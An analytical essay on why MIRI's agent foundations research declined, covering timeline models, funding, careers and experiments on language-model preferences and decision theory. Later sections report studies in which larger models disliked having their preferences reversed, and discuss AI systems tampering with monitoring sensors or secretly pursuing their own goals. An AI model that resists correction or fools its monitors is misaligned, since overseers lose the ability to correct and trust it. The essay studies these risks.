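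In late 2025, while MIRI was raising money, one of its employees, speaking personally, wrote in a forum comment that the team had been "a slam dunk at the time" and that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Praise from an insider during a fundraiser is weak evidence, and outsiders have built on few of the team's results. But the praise was selective, since the employee described a different research push in the same comment as a good bet that had produced essentially nothing.

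MIRI has not returned to agent foundations as a priority in 2026. Its June update, *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), describes work to inform policymakers and the public of the need for a global halt, and six new papers from its technical governance team. MIRI's autumn posts were also about policy and public debate.

MIRI still does some technical research. Gretta Duleba (2026), who had led its communications team, wrote in *Gretta Duleba's Shortform* that MIRI "never stopped doing technical alignment research", although this had become a much smaller part of its work. She explained that MIRI needs technical research as well as its other work because it doesn't want to halt AI forever and will eventually need a technical solution. Duleba left on good terms near the beginning of the year and now works full time on natural abstractions with Wentworth.

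### What a short deadline does to a sound theory

The constant-rate model of MIRI's eleven years without success also shows how much timelines alone can change the case for an agenda. If researchers would complete an achievable theory at a rate of *r* = 0.03 per year, or after 33 years on average, the chance that they finish before powerful AI arrives in *T* years is

P(theory in time) = 1 − *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup>

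| Years until powerful AI | Chance of having the theory by then |
|---|---|
| 5 | 14% |
| 9 (the median in MIRI's poll) | 24% |
| 14.6 (the mean in MIRI's poll) | 35% |
| 30 | 59% |

If the theory is useful only when it is finished before advanced AI arrives, someone who used to expect that AI in thirty years and now expects it in five should value the research about a quarter as much as before. This would be true even if the researchers had made no mistakes.

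A loss of faith in the theory could have the same effect. A funder who is 80% confident that the agenda is sound and expects powerful AI in five years should give the theory an 11% chance of arriving in time (0.80 × 0.14). So should a funder who is only 19% confident but expects to have thirty years (0.19 × 0.59). Either might close the team, so we can't infer from the closure alone whether the funder doubted the theory or expected too little time to finish it.

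Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, which strengthens the case for slow research. Suppose there is an 80% chance that it arrives in five years and a 20% chance that it takes thirty. The theory then has a 23% chance of being ready in time, and about half of that comes from the less likely thirty-year case. Someone who expects AI soon can therefore still have a good reason to support slow research, particularly if few other people are preparing for the longer timeline.

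The model leaves out partial results, such as concepts for judging practical methods, which might be useful long before anyone has a complete theory. It also assumes a constant rate, which is crude for research that may depend on a few rare insights.

### Was the deadline too short, or the research too slow?

We can use the same model to interpret MIRI's decision. Suppose powerful AI is five years away, but there is a one in ten chance of a halt that delays it by 30 years. The theory has a 14% chance of arriving within five years and a 65% chance within 35, so the possibility of a halt raises its overall chance of arriving in time to 19%. An organisation that works towards a halt and thinks it might succeed should, if anything, value slow theoretical work more than others with the same timelines do.

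Even so, MIRI's leaders chose not to support this theory. Perhaps they thought a halt was too unlikely to affect the decision, or that the team would continue just as well elsewhere. One reader who had drafted an open letter against the decision changed their mind after talking to the team. They concluded that the researchers would be better off at their own institution, where they could raise money and set their own agenda, than at one whose leaders had little hope for their work.

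Alternatively, the leaders may have thought progress would be very slow even with more time. If *r* is 0.003 instead of 0.03, the theory has only a 10% chance of arriving within 35 years, so a halt of that length would help little. This fits Soares and Yudkowsky's belief that alignment was too hard for people at their current level of intelligence. They preferred that people use a long halt to enhance their minds rather than continue the same research.

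A low estimate of *r* is a judgement about the agenda itself, which makes it a stronger criticism than a complaint about the deadline. It deserves weight because Soares and Yudkowsky had helped to create the agenda. But a dead end has a rate of zero, and a very low rate is different if something might raise it. Smarter researchers would raise it, and AI systems that can do mathematics may too.

### Can AI speed up the theory?

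AI systems proved major theorems in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about the unit distance problem, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The problem asks how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* (2026) reports that prominent mathematicians verified the result, and that one of them considered the problem arguably the best known in its field.

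If AI made alignment theorists six times faster, they could do thirty years of work at the old pace in five. *r* would rise from 0.03 to 0.18, and the chance of having the theory within five years would rise from 14% to 59%.

However, the formula depends on *r* times *T*, and AI can change both. If the same systems also made AI development six times faster, *T* would fall from five years to ten months and the theory's chance would still be 14%. Automation helps only if it speeds up work on the theory by a larger factor than it shortens the time left.

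*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to worry about that comparison. Researchers who want to make a model more capable can usually measure the capability they want, so they train the model, test it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers can't safely give a dangerous system the chance to cause serious harm to see what it does. They have to study substitutes, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply to the system they care about.

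Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success (such as proving a theorem), from fuzzy tasks, on which reasonable experts may disagree (such as deciding what a research paper implies). They worry most about fuzzy tasks that humans systematically misjudge, because an AI system trained to satisfy human judges would learn to repeat their errors.

This could go badly even if the AI system isn't trying to deceive anyone. Training for human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that people aren't used to looking for, or rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

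Errors can also arise when researchers combine results that are individually sound. Suppose ten AI-written papers each halve the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, starting from even odds. If the papers are independent, the probability falls to about 0.1%. But if all ten rely on the same assumption, and there is a one in ten chance that it is wrong and the papers provide no evidence, the probability is about 5%, or fifty times higher. Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be common because copies of one model have the same training and may share blind spots.

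### Why proofs might help

The founders of Resolution, the new theory organisation, see this as an argument for doing more theory. AI systems can generate far more research than people can check, so researchers need good ways to discard bad ideas. The founders think "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds. They want to use theory to make predictions and experiments to test them, so that an idea has to pass two checks. If each check missed one false idea in ten, independently of the other, one in a hundred would pass both.

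The founders are aware of the difficulties. Two of them, Irving and Jacob Pfau, wrote the paper on automated alignment with Bowkis and Buhl. They expect their proofs to concern simplified models, so experiments could add confidence even when there is a formal proof. They are also not confident that automation will work in time.

Experiments show that automation can work well when success is easy to measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of AI agents to fix ten known problems, such as deception and flattery, in small language models. The agents proposed training methods, tested them on benchmarks and built on one another's results. Their best methods reduced all ten problems and also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

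Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on every problem, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human ideas. Starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. The comparison favoured the agents because only they could revise their methods after seeing the results. The winning AI method was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated its score.

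The agents did well partly because they could use a benchmark to see which methods worked. Alignment theorists can similarly use a computer to check each step of a formal proof, but that check can't show whether the theorem describes anything important about a real AI system.

### Choosing the right definitions

Resolution's founders suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. Researchers learn it through long experience and close mentoring, and the founders think that in mid-2026 AI systems were still clearly worse at it than the best people. Erdős had already done this part for the unit distance problem by posing an exact question, so anyone who answered it would know what they had proved. Nobody has stated as exactly what it would mean for an AI system to share a person's values.

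People who worked on agent foundations describe conceptual confusion as an obstacle. In 2020 MIRI wrote that research often stalls because people are looking at a problem in the wrong way or have no simple formalism in which to test their intuitions. Demski wrote in 2024 that the bottleneck in AI safety was still confusion about basic concepts, such as human values. Logical induction is a good example of how much overcoming this confusion can help, because most of the results followed from finding the right criterion.

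This limits how much faster proofs can help. If AI made proving instant but sped up nothing else, the benefit would depend on how much of the work was proving.

| Part of the work that is proving | Overall speed-up | Chance of the theory in five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 14% |
| Half | 2 times | 26% |
| Four fifths | 5 times | 53% |
| Nine tenths | 10 times | 78% |

Agent foundations probably belongs near the top of this table, given what its researchers have written about their bottlenecks. Other kinds of alignment theory may be further down. For instance, according to Resolution, research on heuristic arguments, ARC's field, has been producing exact conjectures in complexity theory that outside experts might be able to solve. AI systems could attempt those conjectures immediately. Automation may therefore widen the gap between agent foundations and the rest of theoretical alignment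 before it helps close it.

The table may be too pessimistic, because faster proofs can also help people choose definitions. A theorist often discovers that a definition is wrong by working out its consequences and finding that one is absurd. If that takes an afternoon instead of several months, the theorist can try many more definitions. AI systems may also learn to propose good definitions themselves. Resolution's founders point out that anyone who believes AGI is possible must believe machines can eventually acquire this skill.

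There is little direct evidence so far on how useful current AIs are for agent foundations research. In March 2026 a LessWrong user asked, in *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, whether anyone was trying it. The user suspected such work would be too slow if timelines were short, but thought it was probably worth trying. A theorist who works with David Lorell replied that Lorell tried giving language models problems at least once a day on average. The models were most useful for finding known facts, and could occasionally combine a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. For anything new they were "almost always useless", producing sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense.

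Someone later asked about two newer models, Fable and Sol. One participant replied that they were better at what earlier models had already done fairly well, but that it was too early to judge them on new theory. Another had noticed no significant difference, but admitted they had become lazy about testing.

These are the impressions of a few people, and the most negative one predates the unit distance result by two months. They are weak evidence of what the best models can do at the end of 2026. But they fit the distinction between proving and defining, since the models were already helping with proofs built from known facts while still failing at new concepts.

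If models become good at this, people will still have to recognise useful definitions and know which ones have already failed. The reader who drafted the open letter to MIRI had originally wanted to keep the team so that the research would be ready if AI systems became able to assist with it, and Christiano has made a similar case for preparing theory now. In agent foundations, a few dozen people have much of this knowledge, and since 2024 most of them have had to find their own way to keep working.

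## How did money and careers shape the decline?

Money and jobs help explain why agent foundations stayed small while the rest of the field grew. Almost all the new jobs were in other kinds of research. Money and jobs explain much less about why MIRI closed its team. MIRI's largest grants came when agent foundations was already losing its share of the field, and some independent theorists have found funders since.

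### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, made at least four general grants to MIRI.

| Year | Amount | Period | Main influence on the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Up for renewal after a year | Strong doubts about the research |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | A very favourable review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | The combined judgement of a committee |
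| 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | The combined judgement of a committee |

These add up to $14.6 million. In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered a larger grant that would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers, but decided against it mainly because it had doubts about agent foundations. It still made a smaller grant, partly because MIRI was unlikely to attract traditional funders and partly because the field benefited from people who thought differently. It warned that it probably wouldn't keep renewing its support for more than two or three years without a stronger case for the research.

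Open Philanthropy kept renewing its support for MIRI. In 2017 it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), it still saw the pros and cons of supporting MIRI much as before, but a committee now set the amount by pooling its members' judgements. It gave the same explanation in 2020. MIRI (2020) expected that year's grant, with what remained of the 2019 money, to cover about 60% of its budget for two years. Ben Delo, who co-founded a cryptocurrency exchange, supplied $1.46 million of the 2020 grant.

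These were general grants, so they don't measure funders' confidence in agent foundations alone. By 2020 MIRI's largest research effort was its secret engineering programme. Eight months after the biggest grant, Soares announced that the programme had largely failed.

The 2020 grant seems to have been the last of its kind, and Open Philanthropy does not appear to have explained why there were no more. It may have lost confidence, but MIRI also had little need for the money. MIRI (2025) wrote that gifts in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024, and it spent the least in 2022, two years before the team left.

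MIRI's December 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching funds. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for much of Open Philanthropy's grantmaking. Together these gifts roughly tripled MIRI's reserves. The donors were supporting an organisation that now works mainly on policy, so their gifts are not evidence about the theory. But MIRI could probably afford a new agent foundations team and has not made one a priority, which again suggests that money wasn't the obstacle.

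### How much difference did the funder's doubts make?

The 2016 decision was partly a judgement on the research, so defenders of agent foundations can't blame the decline on it as if it were unrelated to the quality of the work. But the decision had only a small direct effect on headcount. If MIRI had hired six more theorists and kept them, agent foundations would have had 23 of the field's 392 FTEs in 2022, or 5.9% instead of 4.4%. To keep its 2015 share of 17.9%, agent foundations would have needed about 80 FTEs.

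A larger grant might also have influenced other donors. Open Philanthropy worried in 2016 that a big grant would look like an endorsement, and some donors may have read the small one as a warning. The grant records don't show how many did. But MIRI's income rose a great deal over the next four years while agent foundations' share of research kept falling, so a lack of money at MIRI can't have been the main reason for the decline in that period.

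### Grants to individual theorists

Since MIRI's team left, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has been an important source of money for agent foundations. It recommends grants on behalf of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these awards:

| Recipient | Recommended amount |
|---|---|
| Sam Eisenstat's research programme | $593,000 |
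| John Wentworth | $258,000 |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | $244,000 |
| David Lorell | $230,000 |
| James Payor | $202,000 |
| CORAL, Vanessa Kosoy's group | $140,000 |
| Total | $1,667,000 |

That is 4.9% of the $34.33 million in the round, which also covered policy, biosecurity and journalism. Agent foundations had about 1.3% of technical safety researchers that year, so by this measure the fund favoured the field. Eisenstat's programme received more than the $548,000 awarded to the evaluator METR.

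Soares and Bourgon of MIRI were two of the six evaluators on the round's main track. That track accounted for $634,000 of the agent foundations total, and most of the rest came from a separate group of three evaluators. Support for these theorists therefore did not depend on MIRI's leaders, but it did depend on Tallinn, the round's only donor.

The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, many of them to individuals, and once gave Kosoy $100,000 for the learning-theoretic agenda. Its payout reports show that money became harder to get shortly before MIRI's team had to seek funding. From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund recommended $13.0 million and accepted 37% of applications, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues' *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (2023). For the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues reported $6.29 million in grants and an acceptance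 rate of 19%.

The fund's monthly grant total fell by 30%, from about $810,000 to $570,000, while applications seem to have risen from roughly 55 a month to 75. The average grant stayed at about $37,000 or $38,000, so the fund mostly made fewer grants rather than smaller ones. These figures cover all applicants, so theorists may have done better or worse than the rest.

### Were theorists scarce or merely unfunded?

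In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for alignment research. This was large for the field, as Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the British research agency ARIA. The fund had grown to £27 million by 20 February 2026, when the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced £5.6 million from OpenAI.

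UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60. The average grant was about £450,000, roughly sixteen times the Long-Term Future Fund's average.

The call was unusually welcoming to theorists. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, UK AISI deliberately concentrated on areas it thought the safety community underrated, and in *Our priority research areas* it put the most theoretical topics first. Two of the fund's advisers, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, told AISI that they supported its search for provable guarantees.

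AISI has not said how much of the £27 million went to theory, and theory would be hard to separate from the other work. Some projects are plainly theoretical. According to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, Benjamin Van Roy will develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, including what a system should be designed to remember or forget.

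Other projects mix theory and engineering. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a network will learn. They plan to test it on models of meaningful size. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them.

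Even if only a quarter of the money went to theory, that would be about £6.75 million, more than MIRI's total spending in any year from 2019 to 2024. But it would be spread over the life of the grants, and little of it may have gone to agent foundations.

The response suggests that many academics will work on alignment if someone pays them. It is weaker evidence that good theoretical projects lacked funding. AISI rejected about 700 applications at the first stage, where it judged relevance, feasibility and the team's ability, among other things. It rejected only 41 more at the second stage. Funding all 41 at the average amount would have cost another £18 million, and AISI presumably had good reasons to reject some of them. Applying also takes little effort, and some applicants may have relabelled work they were already doing.

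The founders of Sequent, now called Resolution, still consider the shortage of experienced researchers one of the bottlenecks to spending money on alignment. This is compatible with 800 applications, because a good economist or complexity theorist can start on a well-posed question in their own field without knowing much about alignment, but few people can come up with such questions or lead a new research agenda. AISI had written its questions for each discipline, and its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans.

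Agent foundations probably suffers more from this second shortage, because much of its difficulty is in finding the right definitions. More money could attract mathematicians, but they would need someone to tell them which mathematics to do. They would also need assurance that the funding would last, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* warned that the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

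### The pull of other careers

A young researcher who admired agent foundations could still have had good reasons to do something else.

Jobs were the most obvious influence, because few of the new positions at safety organisations or AI companies were in agent foundations. A company job comes with a regular salary, whereas an independent theorist might have to apply for a new grant every year. Large grants also went to nonprofits doing other kinds of research. FAR.AI, which does much of its work on existing models, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). That is twice the total of Open Philanthropy's four grants to MIRI.

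Moving to a company can also change what a researcher studies. Resolution's founders decided against joining one. They believe safety research at AI companies "has collapsed into too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. They argue that a researcher who joins with a promise of freedom to try something else might still find it hard to resist working on the next model's urgent problems.

AI companies attract experimentalists with their computing power and the largest models. Theorists traditionally needed little computing power, so they were cheap to support and could work anywhere. That advantage is shrinking as AI systems take on more of the research. Resolution's founders also think companies may share their strongest models only with organisations that have good security. Someone working alone on a grant would struggle to afford that security or large amounts of computing power.

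Training programmes tend to reproduce the field's existing mix of research. Suppose 95 mentors run experiments, five do agent foundations, and each trains three people to do similar work. The next generation will have 285 experimentalists and 15 theorists, even if no one has decided that theory is less valuable. Newcomers can enter agent foundations through Demski's mentoring at MATS, but the route is narrow. Resolution may not widen it much at first, as it does not plan to hire people who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders worry that recruiting experienced researchers from other groups could even leave beginners with fewer opportunities.

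Experiments also give beginners something to show. A student who tests a method on an existing model can often write a paper within months, and even a negative result may be publishable. If the student instead spends those months on a definition that turns out to be wrong, they may have nothing to put in a job application. MIRI's staff had the added problem that its secrecy kept them from showing outsiders much of their work.

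Reputation also mattered. In 2016, Open Philanthropy wrote that one of its reservations about MIRI was that the organization's undiplomatic style had made some mainstream AI researchers reluctant to work on the risks of AI, for fear of being associated with MIRI. Experimental safety research later became respectable work at companies and universities, but agent foundations remained closely associated with MIRI.

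It is hard to tell which of these pressures was strongest, because headcounts show where people work but not which jobs they turned down or what they would have worked on if every option had paid the same.

### Wentworth's postmortem

John Wentworth, one of the researchers behind natural latents, thinks such pressures have misdirected most of the field. His *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) compares alignment researchers to a drunk who dropped his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

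Wentworth's main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary new researchers, Alice and Bob. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she realises she is getting nowhere and moves to governance. Bob works on debate between AI systems. He produces some small results, feels he is making progress and keeps his funding. In Wentworth's opinion, Bob's results do nothing for the most important problems, but they are much easier to measure than Bob's effect on humanity's survival.

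This process can reshape a field quickly. Suppose 100 people start on an easier problem and 100 on a harder one. Each year, 80% of those on the easier problem have results to show, compared with 20% on the harder one, and funders renew only the people with results. After three years, 51 people are left on the easier problem and about one on the harder. If the harder problem were a dead end that never produced results, nobody would be left on it. Counting researchers would hardly distinguish a hard problem from a dead end, so under these conditions a problem's popularity mostly reflects how easy it is.

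Wentworth adds that AI companies also select ideas. A chief executive who wants to build powerful AI quickly and needs a safety strategy will prefer the adviser whose views are easier to reconcile with speed.

He also thinks that individuals avoid hard problems without noticing. A third researcher, Carol, realizes that a system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it, so nobody would know when something goes wrong. She briefly wonders how to manage without reliable sensors, has no idea where to begin, and turns to something easier. Afterwards she justifies the choice, for example by saying that her work will help with near-term systems, which can then solve the harder problem.

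Wentworth blames much of the decline on recruitment. He says university clubs in effective altruism, a movement to find the most effective ways of doing good, brought in many undergraduates who lacked the background to make progress on the hardest problems. He would rather recruit people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist into a community mostly separate from the current field.

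Bob's subject, debate, has a large theoretical side, and Wentworth says explicitly that theorists aren't the only people who make progress on hard problems, so his argument is not simply a defence of theory against experiments. If he is right, selection would have favoured the theoretical questions that were easiest to make progress on, which may be one reason debate and learning theory gained researchers while agent foundations lost them.

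### Is an easier problem a better one?

Researchers have good reason to care whether they can make progress. If solving a hard problem is worth ten times as much as solving an easier one, but the chance of success is 2% instead of 50%, the easier problem has two and a half times the expected value (0.50 × 1 against 0.02 × 10). Alice's decision to leave looks sensible on these numbers.

The calculation changes if, as Wentworth believes, the easier problem is worth almost nothing for aligning superintelligent AI. He assumes this and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. He also concedes that the easy problems could be the right ones, since selection would favour them either way. His account can therefore explain why some work is popular, but it doesn't show that the work is useless.

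Early steps are also hard to judge. One commenter on a related discussion recalled GPT-2, a 2019 language model known for writing a made-up news story about unicorns. At the time, nobody could be sure whether it was a step towards general AI or an amusing distraction. The commenter thought efforts to understand the inner workings of current models might be just as hard to judge.

Other critics argued that Wentworth undervalues feedback. Physicists can pursue bold theories because experiments eventually eliminate the bad ones. Where experiments are lacking, as in string theory, physicists argue for decades about whether the work is worthwhile. One reader suspected that agent foundations researchers also choose problems because they are easier to work on, in their case elegant mathematics about simplified models. An early contributor to the work on cooperation through Löb's theorem nearly agreed.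 He called agent foundations an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, but saw little connection to the AI systems that companies are now developing. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) points out that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and rough intuitions, and expects alignment to be similar.

However, feedback helps correct only the errors it reveals. In Carol's problem, a system that controls the sensors can make failure look like success, and more experiments with the same sensors would not reveal the failure. Theory could help by identifying where ordinary tests would mislead people. But theorists also need a way to catch their own mistakes, and a proof can't show whether they chose the right assumptions. Another theorist, whom MIRI used to support, proposed developing mathematical theory alongside experiments designed to test it. That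 seems a better response to the critics than Wentworth's preference for a separate community, which might remove some bad incentives but would also remove some useful criticism.

Wentworth's argument about rationalisation is the weakest part of his case. He predicts that people who avoid a hard problem will always find a new excuse when someone refutes the last one. But a researcher with a sound reason would also remain unconvinced, so remaining unconvinced is no evidence that a researcher is wrong. One of the organisers of ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth praised, shared some of his concerns but objected to his blanket dismissals and called research on debate vitally important.

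The selection account fits newcomers better than it fits MIRI. Yudkowsky had worked on the hard problem for more than a decade and Soares for several years. MIRI had money in reserve, and neither of them left for easier technical work. But their decision may have influenced people who were still choosing a subject. The theorist MIRI used to support wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything like its approach was doomed. Some of them may never have examined the theory themselves.

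## Did language models make the theory irrelevant?

Language models made agent foundations largely obsolete as a guide to building powerful AI, because companies built it without a theory of intelligence. People may still need theory to align what they have built, and several recent experiments have found that trained networks have some of the properties theorists described. But no one has yet turned those findings into a method that makes the most advanced models safer.

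The case for irrelevance combines three claims:

- The agenda assumed that powerful AI would require a theory of intelligence, and companies showed otherwise by training larger networks on more data.
- Trained networks do not resemble the idealised agents that theorists studied.
- Engineers could not apply even correct theorems to these networks.

Any of these could be true without the others, and the evidence for the third is much stronger than for the first two.

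### Powerful AI without a blueprint

In June 2026 a commenter on *PSA*, Nguyen and Barnett's post, wrote that theoretical alignment was "in a slump" because it was hard to see how it fits with language models. The commenter recalled that five years earlier, people had assumed AGI would need fundamental insights into intelligence and had hoped the same insights would show how to steer it. Instead, companies found that they needed only enough data and computing power, plus design improvements that came mostly from trial and error. The commenter expected alignment to develop the same way, with researchers asking narrow questions such as whether people can catch a language model going wrong by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

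This is a fair account of what many people expected. MIRI's 2017 programme, for example, was a search for a new way to build AI, and language models overtook it. But Soares and Fallenstein had accepted that engineers might succeed without a theory, while doubting that anyone could then align the result. The success of language models doesn't show whether that doubt was right.

Other theorists took neural networks as their starting point. In November 2016, six years before ChatGPT, Christiano wrote about "prosaic AGI", meaning AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about how intelligence works. He gave it a more than 10% chance and thought it should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. He also explained why theorists could start before they knew how AGI would be designed. If the most likely design has a one in four chance of being right, theorists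 who assume it will waste three quarters of their effort on average, so knowing the design in advance would make them at most four times as productive.

One person who replied to the "slump" comment made a similar point about ARC, whose researchers intend to apply their methods directly to language models. The same person suggested that theory might also look less attractive now because, as AI improves, the practical problems of current models come to resemble the long-run problems, which makes incremental work more appealing. This would draw people away from theory even if theory were as likely to succeed as before.

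The first claim therefore counts against people who wanted a theory in order to build AI, but not against theorists who expected neural networks all along.

### Do the theorems describe neural networks?

A critic who replied to Wentworth's postmortem argued that early theorists had relied on loose analogies with evolution and on convenient assumptions, such as unlimited computing power or a strict boundary between an agent and its world. Real neural networks have limited computing power, and researchers can inspect and alter their internals. The critic thought that decision theory described their behavior poorly, and that the field's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment on neural networks.

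The complaint about boundaries is out of date, because work on embedded agency began by rejecting the assumption that an agent is clearly separated from its environment. The complaint about computing power is fairer, because the algorithm for logical induction, the agenda's best result, needs too much computation to run at a useful scale.

Altair's more general defence is that agency does not depend on what an agent is made of. In *Agent foundations* he compares agency to computation. Alan Turing worked out the limits of computing machines in 1936, before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, and his results apply to every computer made since. Theorists also worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had built a quantum computer. If agency is like computation, theorems about agents will apply to neural networks as well.

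This works only for networks that meet the theorem's assumptions, and a proof can't show which ones do. In a long reply to Altair, a critic suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a clean definition, since attempts to define many other intuitive ideas as cleanly have failed. The critic also thought that a theory of agency should help us understand people and current AI models, which act like agents in some ways and not in others. Altair disagrees about the models because he thinks they don't display the phenomenon he is trying to understand.

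That was easier to defend when he wrote it in 2025. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described cybersecurity tests in which a single model worked towards one goal for 10 to 34 hours. When one model could not pay for the phone number it needed to register an email address, it searched until it found a free email provider it could use. If agency does not depend on what an agent is made of, systems like this are reasonable places to look for it.

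### Coherent preferences

Suppose an agent prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap until it was back to its original drink. Theorists have long used arguments like this to predict that capable agents will avoid such cycles and act as if they were maximising a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this pattern in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had each model choose between pairs of them. They asked each question in both orders, to allow for any tendency to pick the first option. They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>* and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, choosing the values that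 best fitted the model's answers under this formula:

P(model chooses *x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) ÷ √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which here turns a difference in utility into a probability. When two outcomes have equal average utilities, the model should choose each half the time.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes formed a cycle. Random answers would produce cycles in 25% of sets, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. Utilities also fitted the choices of larger models better. In a separate test with open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave the answer with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

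Mazeika and colleagues also tested corrigibility. They described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed, and measured how favorably the model ranked those futures. Larger models were more averse to large reversals. This is consistent with the prediction by MIRI's researchers that capable agents would want to protect their goals, but a stated dislike of change doesn't show that a model would resist it.

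The coherence argument predicted the direction of these results years before the models existed, although the utilities came from fitting a formula to the models' answers. The argument may also have been right for the wrong reason. According to it, agents become coherent because incoherent ones lose out, but nobody penalized these models for having circular preferences. They may have learned consistent preferences from human writing, or simply become better at answering questions consistently.

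The evidence was less favorable to Soares and Fallenstein's argument that capable agents would have incentives to take resources and resist their operators. In the experiment, more capable models were generally more averse to coercive power, and models' moderate liking for other kinds of power did not change with capability. Training models to be harmless might produce these answers without removing the underlying incentive, so they are only weak evidence against the theory.

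### Playing against a copy

Many AI agents now run on the same few models, so an agent may well interact with a copy of itself. This makes the prisoner's dilemma between identical programs, which interested MIRI, seem less remote from engineering than it once did.

Causal decision theory holds the copy's choice fixed and recommends betrayal. Evidential decision theory recommends whichever action would be the best news, which here is cooperating, because it suggests the copy will cooperate too. Caspar Oesterheld, Emery Cooper and colleagues wrote a set of questions about such problems and found that more capable language models tended to favour the evidential answers. Anthropic later found the same trend in its tests of Claude Opus 4.7.

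Emery Cooper looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with the evidential answer. On 13 of them, MIRI's functional decision theory gives the same answer as the evidential theory, so a preference for MIRI's theory can't explain the disagreement on those. Cooper left out another 16 questions because they also tested other attitudes. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program will produce an agent that reasons causally, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 answered no all four times. The scores count this as a causal answer, but a model could favour the evidential theory and still see no duty to warn.

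Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour more directly in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* They had nine models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar its opponent was, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, collecting ten decisions in each condition. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the older GPT-4o betrayed its opponent almost every time. When told the similarity, six of the nine always betrayed at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, first reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%.

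Many of the models' written explanations treated the similarity score as the probability that the opponent would make the same choice. Suppose, using textbook values for illustration, that mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points and mutual betrayal gives each 1, while a lone betrayer gets 5 and the victim gets nothing. If the opponent copies the player with probability *b* and otherwise betrays, cooperating is worth 3*b* and betraying is worth 1, so the player should cooperate when *b* is above 33%. If the opponent instead does the opposite whenever it doesn't copy the player, betraying is worth *b* + 5(1 − *b*), and the threshold rises to 71%. A purely causal reasoner would betray at every similarity score, as GPT-5.4 mini did, even at 100%.

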